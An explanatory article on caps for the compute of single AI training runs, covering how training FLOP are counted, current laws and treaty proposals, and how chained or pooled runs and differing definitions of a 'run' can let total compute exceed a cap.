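# Compute caps on single AI training runs, and how chained or pooled runs can escape them

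## Training compute and how it is counted

A per-run compute cap forbids any single training run of an AI model from using more than a set amount of arithmetic, known as training compute. Regulators are drawn to this measure for practical reasons. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, that outsiders can check it to some degree, and that it roughly tracks both what a model can do and what it cost. But a developer can build one model through several runs, one after another (chaining) or side by side (pooling), and each run may stay under the cap even if their total exceeds it.

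### Weights, steps and checkpoints

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, with a fixed recipe for combining them with a text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. It makes a good worked example because Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes its training in unusual detail.

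Training starts with weights that predict nothing useful and improves them in small steps. In each step, the computer runs a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), measures the error in its predictions, and works backwards to calculate how changing each weight would alter that error (the backward pass). The results are called gradients. A rule called the optimizer then uses the gradients, along with running averages it keeps from earlier steps, to adjust every weight slightly and reduce the error. Meta increased its batches from 4 million tokens to 16 million during training and scheduled 1.2 million steps for the main stage.

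A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, often with the optimizer's state, from which training can resume. Developers save checkpoints largely to avoid losing progress when training is interrupted. In one 54-day stretch of the Llama training, Meta counted 466 interruptions. Of these, 419 were unplanned, mostly because of hardware problems, and the failure of one chip could force the entire job to restart. Everybody would still call this a single run. But resuming after a chip failure is mathematically the same as starting a new run from the same checkpoint, so a rule that needs to distinguish the two has to define what counts as a new run.

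### The phases of training

Most training compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens in three stages: a long main stage, then about 800 billion tokens of longer documents, then a short stage on selected high-quality data. Meta averaged several checkpoints from the last stage to produce the final pre-trained model.

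Post-training turns this general predictor into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the optimizer shifts the weights towards those that scored well. Meta ran six rounds of fine-tuning and preference training and avoided the more complex reinforcement learning methods, which it considered less stable.

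The compute used in these later phases varies widely. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1 percent as much compute as its pre-training. The estimate is rough because they had to guess the batch size, and because the 9,000 steps it is based on may cover only one of Meta's six rounds, in which case the share would be nearer 6 percent. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length, they cite a share of about 20 percent, which they say they would not have expected a year earlier.

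Reinforcement learning also complicates the counting, because generating the attempts uses compute too. The extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. By the same study's figures, generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on that move about 10^11. Counting only the weight updates would miss more than 99 percent of the work. The section on what counts as one run discusses whether the definition of "cumulative compute" in a law should include such work.

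### FLOP and FLOP/s

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of hardware. According to NVIDIA, its H100 chip, which Meta used, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format common in training. A cap on a run limits total FLOP, and a slow cluster can reach the same total as a fast one by running for longer.

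Many papers write "FLOPs" for both the number of operations and the number per second. Others use the petaFLOP/s-day, the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day, which is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Counts can also differ by a factor of two, because chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined instruction, which some software counts as one operation and chip makers count as two. The research organisation Epoch AI, which keeps a widely used database of models, counts two, as it explains in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. A cap that didn't specify how to count these instructions would be ambiguous by a factor of two.

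### Counting from the model

The first method needs only the size of the model and the amount of data:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. The backward pass calculates how the error depends on each layer's weights and on each layer's inputs. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, which adds 4. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, already used this accounting.

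For Llama 3.1 405B, the calculation is 6 × (405 × 10^9 parameters) × (15.6 × 10^12 tokens), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Meta gives.

The rule ignores most of the computation in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the text. That computation grows with the length of the text. The omission makes little difference for Llama, for which Erben and colleagues report a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 operations, about 6 percent from the rule's estimate. It would matter more for a model trained mainly on very long texts. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for any given token, N should include only the active weights. If a developer freezes part of a model and trains the rest, each frozen weight takes about 4 operations per token instead of 6. If a developer trains on the same data more than once, each pass adds to the total.

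### Counting from the hardware

The second method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of its chips' peak speed that a run achieves. It is always well below 1 because chips wait for data from memory and for one another across the network, and cannot do every calculation in parallel. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs, while Erben and colleagues allow for 20 to 60 percent.

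Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page with training figures for the whole Llama 3.1 family, lists 30.84 million chip-hours (chips × time) for the 405B model, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. Multiplying by each chip's peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s and by 0.40 utilisation gives about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The reported utilisation range gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

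This is about 16 percent above the result of 6ND. A likely reason is that chip-hours include time the chips spent idle or repeating work after a failure. Meta says more than 90 percent of the elapsed time was useful training. Subtracting a tenth lowers the hardware count to 4.0 × 10^25, very near the detailed count. The match may be partly luck, since the published hours do not separate pre-training from later phases.

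Llama's training compute is easy to calculate because Meta published every input to the formula. For an older image model, ImageGPT, OpenAI reported only that training took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an earlier NVIDIA chip. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit format and 30 percent utilisation and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50 percent utilisation, the estimate would have been 1.35 × 10^22. The number format matters at least as much. An H100's peak speed doubles from its 16-bit rate to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in an 8-bit format, so an analyst who assumes the wrong format will be off by a factor of two.

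### How far the two counts differ

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods across 23 estimates for models whose developers had disclosed enough to apply both. The results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They propose having developers report both numbers and taking the geometric mean, which for a typical pair is within a factor of 1.18 of each. A large gap between the two numbers would be a reason to look more closely.

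They regard an error of this size as tolerable, because compute thresholds are set a factor of ten apart. That seems right for a threshold that only triggers a duty to report, but the error matters more for a prohibition, because developers then have a reason to train right up to the limit. A run that comes to 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP by one method may come to 1.1 × 10^25 by the other, so whether a cap of 10^25 permits it would depend on the method. A cap therefore has to specify the counting method or state a margin of error.

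The two methods also require companies to disclose different information. Counting from the model requires its architecture and the size of its training data, both of which companies guard. Counting from hardware requires less sensitive information and covers every training technique, including the generation of attempts in reinforcement learning, but it cannot show how the FLOP were divided among activities. If a regulator must choose one method, Erben and colleagues lean towards the hardware count, as long as the law does not exempt particular techniques.

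Outsiders who study closed models often lack the inputs for either formula. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. For GPT-4, it had to rely on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Depending on its confidence, Epoch AI rates its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or about 31, and errors that large can place a model on either side of almost any cap.

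### Many chips, one model

A single H100 working at the 400 trillion FLOP/s that Meta achieved would need about 3,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B, so developers divide the work among many chips. Data parallelism is the form of division that matters most for per-run caps. Several copies of the model train at once on different text, and after every step they combine their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. Meta ran 128 copies for much of the training, each spread across 128 chips. With 16 million tokens in a batch, one step took about 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP, which the cluster could perform in roughly six seconds. In that time the copies had to exchange gradients for 405 billion weights, about 1.6 terabytes per copy at four bytes a number. This normally requires very fast links, and Meta's chips communicated at 400 gigabits per second inside one data centre building.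 If copies could exchange updates far less often, they would no longer need to share a building or look like one run from outside. Low-communication training, covered in the section on pooling, aims to remove the need to share a building.

### The scale of current runs

Caps and thresholds are usually powers of ten, which are hard to picture, so it helps to translate each one into the model a developer would train with that much compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-examined an influential study of how to divide compute between model size and data, and found that about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. Putting D = 20N into the 6ND rule gives the sizes below. The last column assumes 16,384 H100s running without interruption at Meta's speed of 400 trillion FLOP/s each.

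| Training compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Time on Meta's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.8 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 18 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 177 days |

These sizes are only a guide, and a cap on FLOP does not cap model size. At 10^26 FLOP, the fit of Besiroglu and colleagues is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, or models of roughly 2 trillion down to 650 billion parameters. Developers also deliberately depart from the optimum because smaller models are cheaper to run. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 36 trillion tokens and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-8B has less than a tenth of the parameters of the model in the table's first row but took more compute to train.

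Training GPT-3 in 2020 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and training Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Llama 3.1 405B used about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3. That is above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier models, the most advanced of their time, grew four- to fivefold a year after 2018. Erben and colleagues note that xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024. At Meta's speed per chip, a cluster of that size would pass 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Epoch AI has projected that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

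Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 is the largest training total given here that is based on a developer's own full account. None of the totals, from developers or independent analysts, is for a closed frontier model of 2026. The growth rate suggests that such models used considerably more compute, but extrapolating from it cannot show whether a particular run stayed under a particular cap.

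## What a cap on each training run is meant to do

A per-run cap applies before a model exists. Safety rules for most products govern sale and use, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy, and running it takes far less hardware than training it did. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty around such a cap at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned mainly with the risk of human extinction from AI. They argue that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would also have to control how people run models, which takes more invasive measures. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so they use compute as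 a stand-in.

### Caps, thresholds and other limits

A per-run cap limits only the size of each run. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could finish a run of 9 × 10^23, start another the next day, and train as many models as it had money for.

A compute threshold is also a number of FLOP, but a developer that passes it may keep training and takes on duties such as reporting or testing.

A limit on FLOP/s restricts the speed of hardware but not the total compute a training run can use, although in practice the total is limited by how long a developer is willing to wait. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of a limit of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s per owner, which is about five H100s. At the speed Meta achieved per chip, five H100s would take about 16 years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP.

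A limit on cluster size restricts how many chips an owner may connect or keep in one place. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also includes such a limit, forbidding clusters above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. On optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

A total compute budget limits all the computation a developer does in a given period, including failed experiments. Barnett's example is 10^21 FLOP a month. Splitting a job into smaller runs may gain a developer a great deal under a per-run cap, but it gains nothing under a total budget because every run counts toward the same limit.

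### What the laws require

No law described here forbids a training run because of its size. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 FLOP in training. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

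California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires their developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, imposes similar duties at the same threshold but does not take effect until 2027. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, until President Trump rescinded it.

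A threshold and a cap may have to move in opposite directions as the technology improves. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would catch many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for regulators to examine properly. On that view, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. A cap meant to keep a particular level of capability out of reach would have to fall, because better methods reach the same level with less compute.

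### Proposals for real caps

Proposals for an outright ban go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that borrowed principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Two proposals from 2025 include specific numbers.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, who would see the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Smaller runs would need no approval. Post-training would be banned above 10^23 FLOP, a lower limit aimed at models that predate the treaty. By the draft's count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. The treaty could not undo these models, since anyone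 can download the weights of many of them, but it could forbid large further training. The 10^23 limit is tight. Supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times that much compute, even though this was only about 1 percent of the compute used in its pre-training.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap below the state of the art, at a level where they expect models to be harmless given current methods, with some room for those methods to improve. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model when the draft appeared, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The researchers cite arms control as precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits low enough that the signatories had to scrap existing warships. A numerical cap also leaves less room for dispute than a description of forbidden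 capabilities. The researchers call their numbers guesses, however, and the treaty's technical body could change them unless the United States or China vetoed the change. The body could also allow training above the cap for work such as medical AI or self-driving cars.

The other proposal, in *Chapter 8* of Aguirre's online essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), is much more permissive. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence by controlling the hardware it needs. The essay's *Appendixes* propose banning models that take more than 10^27 FLOP to train, and banning running any model faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. The United States would first impose a pause on its own authority and then negotiate an international agency, which could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms or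 raise it if safety research justified that. Aguirre counts the compute of earlier models towards the total, so his limit applies to cumulative compute and is a per-run cap only in a loose sense.

| Rule | Level | Consequence above that level |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, testing, incident reports, security |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Published safety information, incident reports |
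| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | Similar to California |
| US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | 10^26 FLOP | Reporting to the federal government |
| Scher and colleagues (proposal) | 10^22 FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues (proposal) | 10^23 FLOP, post-training | Prohibition |
| Scher and colleagues (proposal) | 10^24 FLOP, any run | Prohibition |
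| Aguirre (proposal) | 10^25 FLOP | Registration |
| Aguirre (proposal) | 10^27 FLOP | Prohibition |

The two prohibition thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. At Meta's speed per chip, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^27 in about 290 days. Scher and colleagues want to stop the advance of general AI well short of danger, while Aguirre wants a backstop against the most extreme systems and relies on liability and licensing for the rest. But both caps work only if capability rises with training compute, developers can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists, large runs need hardware that is hard to hide, and training happens in separate runs that an inspector can count.

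### Does capability follow compute?

The evidence that more training compute makes models more capable comes mostly from pre-training. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which those from larger runs predicted text with clearly less error. Compute is less closely linked to useful abilities, since it roughly predicts a model's average score across many tests but poorly predicts its performance on any single task. A cap can therefore limit models' general capability, but it cannot guarantee that a model trained below it lacks a particular dangerous skill.

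The main objection is algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that reach the same result with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, then after t years a cap of C permits what would have taken

C × g^t

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a fixed cap permits more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues and Barnett both use an estimate of g = 3. At that rate, a run capped at 10^24 FLOP could achieve in just over two years what takes 10^25 FLOP at the start. After three years it could achieve what used to take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, not far below the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Other estimates of g are higher, with one around 6 and another between 16 and 60. At 60, the compute needed would fall tenfold in about seven months.

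Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how progress is measured. The threefold estimate is based on how well models predict text. The highest estimates are based on how soon a model trained with less compute matches an older one on tests of ability, so they also include gains from better data, better post-training and learning from the outputs of stronger models. Under a strict cap, nobody could build new, stronger models to learn from, so the fastest rates might not last. Even so, nobody can reliably predict when a given cap would stop working.

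Averages also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. That one change equaled close to two years of progress at the threefold rate.

Developers have also improved models without a larger pre-training run. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, its less capable predecessor. OpenAI had apparently put more of its effort into post-training. Reinforcement learning has taken a growing share of training compute. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 also compute for longer when they answer, and a cap on training does not cover this inference. Erben and colleagues conclude that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

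A cap can still be useful despite these problems. It can count reinforcement learning, which is a form of training, and Aguirre's separate limit on running speed is an attempt to cover inference. As for GPT-5, a cap can work even if some larger runs don't produce better models, as long as a developer held to less compute ends up with a weaker model than it could otherwise have made. Erben and colleagues observe that the industry has tended to reinvest efficiency gains in larger models instead of spending less, which suggests that limiting compute does have this effect.

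Algorithmic progress is a harder problem because it will eventually make any fixed cap ineffective. One remedy is to keep lowering the cap, but if it falls threefold each year, the clusters that inspectors have to watch shrink at the same rate, until ordinary consumer computers come into scope. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. They propose restricting the research itself. Their treaty would ban work that advances frontier AI and allow only approved techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP. They expect this to be enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, though they say plainly that they dislike the idea. These restrictions make the full proposal far more intrusive than a compute cap alone would be.

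### Would a cap slow the algorithms too?

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap might slow the very progress that erodes it. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, looked for evidence of this in the history of two families of open models. He listed 36 innovations in pre-training that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each one he went back to the original paper, added up the compute of all the models trained in its experiments, and recorded the speed of the hardware. Some of his figures:

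| Innovation | What it does | Total FLOP | Hardware, trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of current language models | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps values inside the model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides the memory needed for training among chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
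| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

All the experiments in the transformer paper together used 1/25,000 of the compute that Scher and colleagues would allow in one run, and they fit on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of FLOP, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and a researcher can check them without training a whole model. Some of these nine still need many chips. ZeRO, for example, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s, so a limit on hardware could have stopped it, but a limit on FLOP would not have.

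Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute limits. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The FLOP limit in this exercise applies to the total an actor computes in a period. A per-run cap of the same size would have ruled out as many innovations or even fewer, because it would apply separately to each model in a paper's experiments.

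Barnett's figures understate the compute behind each innovation, because published papers rarely include failed experiments. Proof that a method works at large scale also often came in later papers that he did not count. A strict limit might therefore have stopped more innovations than his study suggests. It might also have stopped fewer, because researchers short of compute would economise, test at smaller scale and look for different ideas. The study leaves out post-training and whatever closed laboratories invented for themselves. It also counts every innovation equally, so half of the innovations may have brought much more or much less than half of the gains.

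The compute used to develop new methods is rising, too. Barnett found that it grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4) among innovations that used a measurable amount. If that continued, the median innovation of 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. A limit on total research compute at that level might then slow progress noticeably. A cap of 10^24 FLOP on each run would do less, since researchers could spread the same experiments over many runs, so on present evidence a per-run cap does not prevent the algorithmic progress that would weaken it.

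### Estimating compute before a model exists

Large runs cost so much that nobody starts one without a plan, and the plan contains most of what a regulator needs to estimate the run's compute. Erben and colleagues describe what a developer knows at each stage. Three to twelve months before training, it knows how many chips it will have. One to three months before, it has a rough number of parameters and amount of data. Two to six weeks before, it tests those choices in small-scale experiments. In the last days or weeks, it fixes the configuration and commits the machines. Erben and colleagues would require developers to notify at this point, when the estimate is good and little of the compute has been used.

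Compute is the only thing about a model that developers can know before training it. A regulator who learns of a planned run cannot yet examine the model. This is a drawback for the EU's law, whose duties depend on an assessment of risk, but a prohibition requires only the run's FLOP figure.

An estimate made in advance cannot prove that a run stayed under a cap, because plans change. A developer may extend a run that is going well, or find that its chips perform better than expected. Large-scale post-training also involves a shorter planning period, because the model's design already exists and the developer may need fewer experiments. But the developer can count the compute as the run proceeds and stop at the limit. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors monitor approved runs and that developers be required to report changes as they make them. The advance estimate then only has to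 keep out runs that would clearly break the rule. The count is still uncertain by the margins described in the last section.

### How hard large runs are to hide

Software crosses borders easily, while AI chips are physical goods that few companies can make. Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and electricity demand. They think intelligence services could probably also find sites with around 10,000, but are less sure about smaller ones.

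How well this supports a cap depends on where the cap is set. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take a cluster of 10,000 H100s nearly eight years at Meta's speed per chip, so anyone who wanted to finish in a reasonable time would need a site that others would notice. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1,000 H100s about a month. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, cloud companies often rent customers hundreds or low thousands of chips for weeks to months, for up to tens of millions of dollars, which is enough for runs on the order of 10^24 FLOP. Customers can often reserve the chips within hours or days. Lowering a cap to stay ahead of better algorithms therefore makes violations harder to detect from the hardware.

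A cloud company knows who rents its chips and how many each customer uses, so renting does not hide a developer. A later section discusses whether the company's records could reveal a prohibited run. To find chips that developers own, Scher and colleagues would combine satellite images and power monitoring with sales records, inspections and whistleblowers. Every cluster above their limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a facility that its government has declared and that inspectors can visit. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a declared facility. Scher and colleagues admit that such a low limit would be hard to enforce. A strict cap therefore needs a register of hardware, while a looser one such as Aguirre's could rely more on large clusters being easy to see.

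### If a cap ends or leaks

Some critics object that a cap only postpones progress and makes it more abrupt. Chips keep getting cheaper while the cap is in place, so developers could jump to much larger runs within months of its end. People in the field call this an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions that must both hold for this to happen: the cap must end or fail suddenly, and developers must then be able to catch up with where they would have been.

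Developers seem unlikely to catch up fully after a cap ends. They learn from each run how to do the next, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would presumably go better for a company that had done one of 10^27 the year before. Better models also bring in revenue, investment and staff, and a company under a cap would have had less of each. No one knows how much these effects matter, and there is no close historical parallel to settle it. A government can reduce the danger by planning how the cap will end, for instance by raising it in steps.

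The overhang does not matter if a cap is permanent and nobody can evade it, because developers never get to make the jump. Developers might still make the jump if they can evade the cap.

### One run, one model

The discussion so far assumes that the compute used in a run is the same as the compute behind a model. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, writing that their proposed moment for notification "rests on the premise of discrete training runs". Discrete runs are still the norm, but they think developers may move towards continuous training, in which a model keeps receiving updates and compute builds up with no clear beginning or end. They also describe a future in which companies keep reusing one base model and improve it through post-training that takes little compute. Compute thresholds would then fail as a preventive tool, though they saw no sign of this in 2025.

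The assumption that each model comes from one run matters more for a per-run cap than for a notification rule. The reasons for expecting compute to limit capability apply to all the compute that shaped a model's weights, however the developer divided it up. A per-run cap limits that total only if the model comes from a single run. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP. A developer trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, then does four more runs of the same size, each starting from the previous run's final weights. No run breaks the cap, but 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP have gone into the final model, more than DeepSeek-V3 took. The developer could also do the five runs in parallel and combine the results.

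Experiments are needed to show how well a model trained through chained or pooled runs performs compared with one trained in a single run with the same total compute, and the answer may differ between chaining and pooling. If ten such runs work nearly as well as one long one, and the rule counts each separately, the cap is ten times weaker from the day it takes effect. Algorithmic progress at the threefold yearly rate would take about two years to weaken the cap that much.

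## What counts as one training run

A cap on each run needs a rule for which computation counts as part of the same run. The mathematics of training does not provide one, because resuming from a checkpoint works the same way whether the pause lasted a minute or a year, and whether or not the same company continues the training.

The training of Llama 3.1 405B could count as one run, as nine if each of its three pre-training stages and six rounds of post-training is separate, or as hundreds if every restart after a hardware failure begins a new run. The last definition would make a cap almost meaningless, because a developer with Meta's cluster, which performed about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day, could stay below a cap of 10^24 FLOP by restarting the job once a day.

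### Four places to draw the line

The narrowest workable definition of a training run is one continuous job, from when a training program starts on a cluster until it stops. This is fairly easy to check, because cluster logs and cloud bills show when jobs begin and end. But the definition leaves out anything done to the weights before or after the job.

A regulator could instead count all the compute a developer uses on a project to produce a particular model, including failed experiments and the generation of training data. Restarting a job would then not help the developer stay under the cap. But the developer largely decides where one project ends and the next begins, and the count would leave out compute that other companies used on the same weights.

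Counting by final weights includes every update that shaped the finished model's weights, no matter who made it or when. It leaves out discarded experiments and other models that supplied training data or graded answers.

The broadest definition counts the compute used to train a model and every earlier model that contributed to it, including those whose output it was trained on. It is hard to say where the counting would stop, since text from the internet now contains the output of many models.

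Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP. A company trains a base model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A year later it uses 10^23 FLOP on experiments it discards, then continues training the base model with another 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The text for this second stage comes from an older model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and generating the text took another 10^23 FLOP.

| Definition | What it counts here | Total |
|---|---|---|
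| One continuous job | The larger of the two training jobs | 8 × 10^23 |
| One project, if each year is a separate project | Second year's training, experiments and text generation | 9 × 10^23 |
| One project, if both years belong together | All the company's work, and text generation | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Final weights | Both training jobs | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Whole ancestry | Both jobs, text generation and the older model's training | 4.6 × 10^24 |

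The same model is well under the limit by the first definition and more than four times over it by the last. The total compute used to produce a model's final weights seems the best starting point for a cap, because it helps predict the model's abilities. Existing laws start from a similar total but differ in what they add to it.

### How the laws word it

Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act bases the presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities on "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training". Under Recital 111, part of the explanatory text before the articles, this total covers whatever a developer does before release to make the model more capable. The recital's examples are fine-tuning, pre-training and generating synthetic data.

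The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets this. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer merges several existing models or starts from the weights of one, the compute used to train those weights counts too.

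In its guidelines, the Commission concedes that it is difficult to say where one model ends and another begins, so it treats a model's life as starting with the "large pre-training run", the foundational training that builds general capabilities. Everything the same provider does to the model afterwards counts as part of that model, even after release. A provider whose model starts below the threshold must therefore keep tracking its total compute for as long as the model is in use. The guidelines go somewhat further here than the recital, which covers only work before deployment.

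The guidelines are more lenient toward a company that modifies somebody else's model. The Commission considers such a company the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company can't determine or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The test is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. When it wrote the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifications to reach this level.

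The one-third rule therefore determines who has legal duties, and does not limit how much compute a model may accumulate. A company could take a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and add 2.9 × 10^24. The total would be 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, but the company would normally not count as a provider because it added just under a third of the original compute. The rule may be a sensible way to spare small firms paperwork, but a prohibition that used it would let a model's total compute grow with each new owner.

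California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". According to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, this total must include "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The Future of Privacy Forum, in its explanation of the law, *California’s SB 53*, interprets this as cumulative compute.

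The wording does not define "material" or mention synthetic data, teacher models or merging. The law's duties apply to a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the definition. This seems to leave out a company that adds a modest amount of training to another company's model, even if the total exceeds 10^26. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition, taking into account whether developers can apply it before training and whether outsiders can verify the result.

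Both laws are clearer on this point than the earlier American executive order. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted under that order.

### Three counting rules

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues tried to write rules that would still apply when training methods changed. A list of techniques would soon be out of date, so they count any computation that directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The developer may leave out any other computation.

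Ordinary training meets the first condition, as does training in which part of the model stays frozen. Work such as choosing the next examples based on what the model currently gets wrong meets the second. Cleaning a dataset meets neither, because the developer could do it at any time and use the result for a different model.

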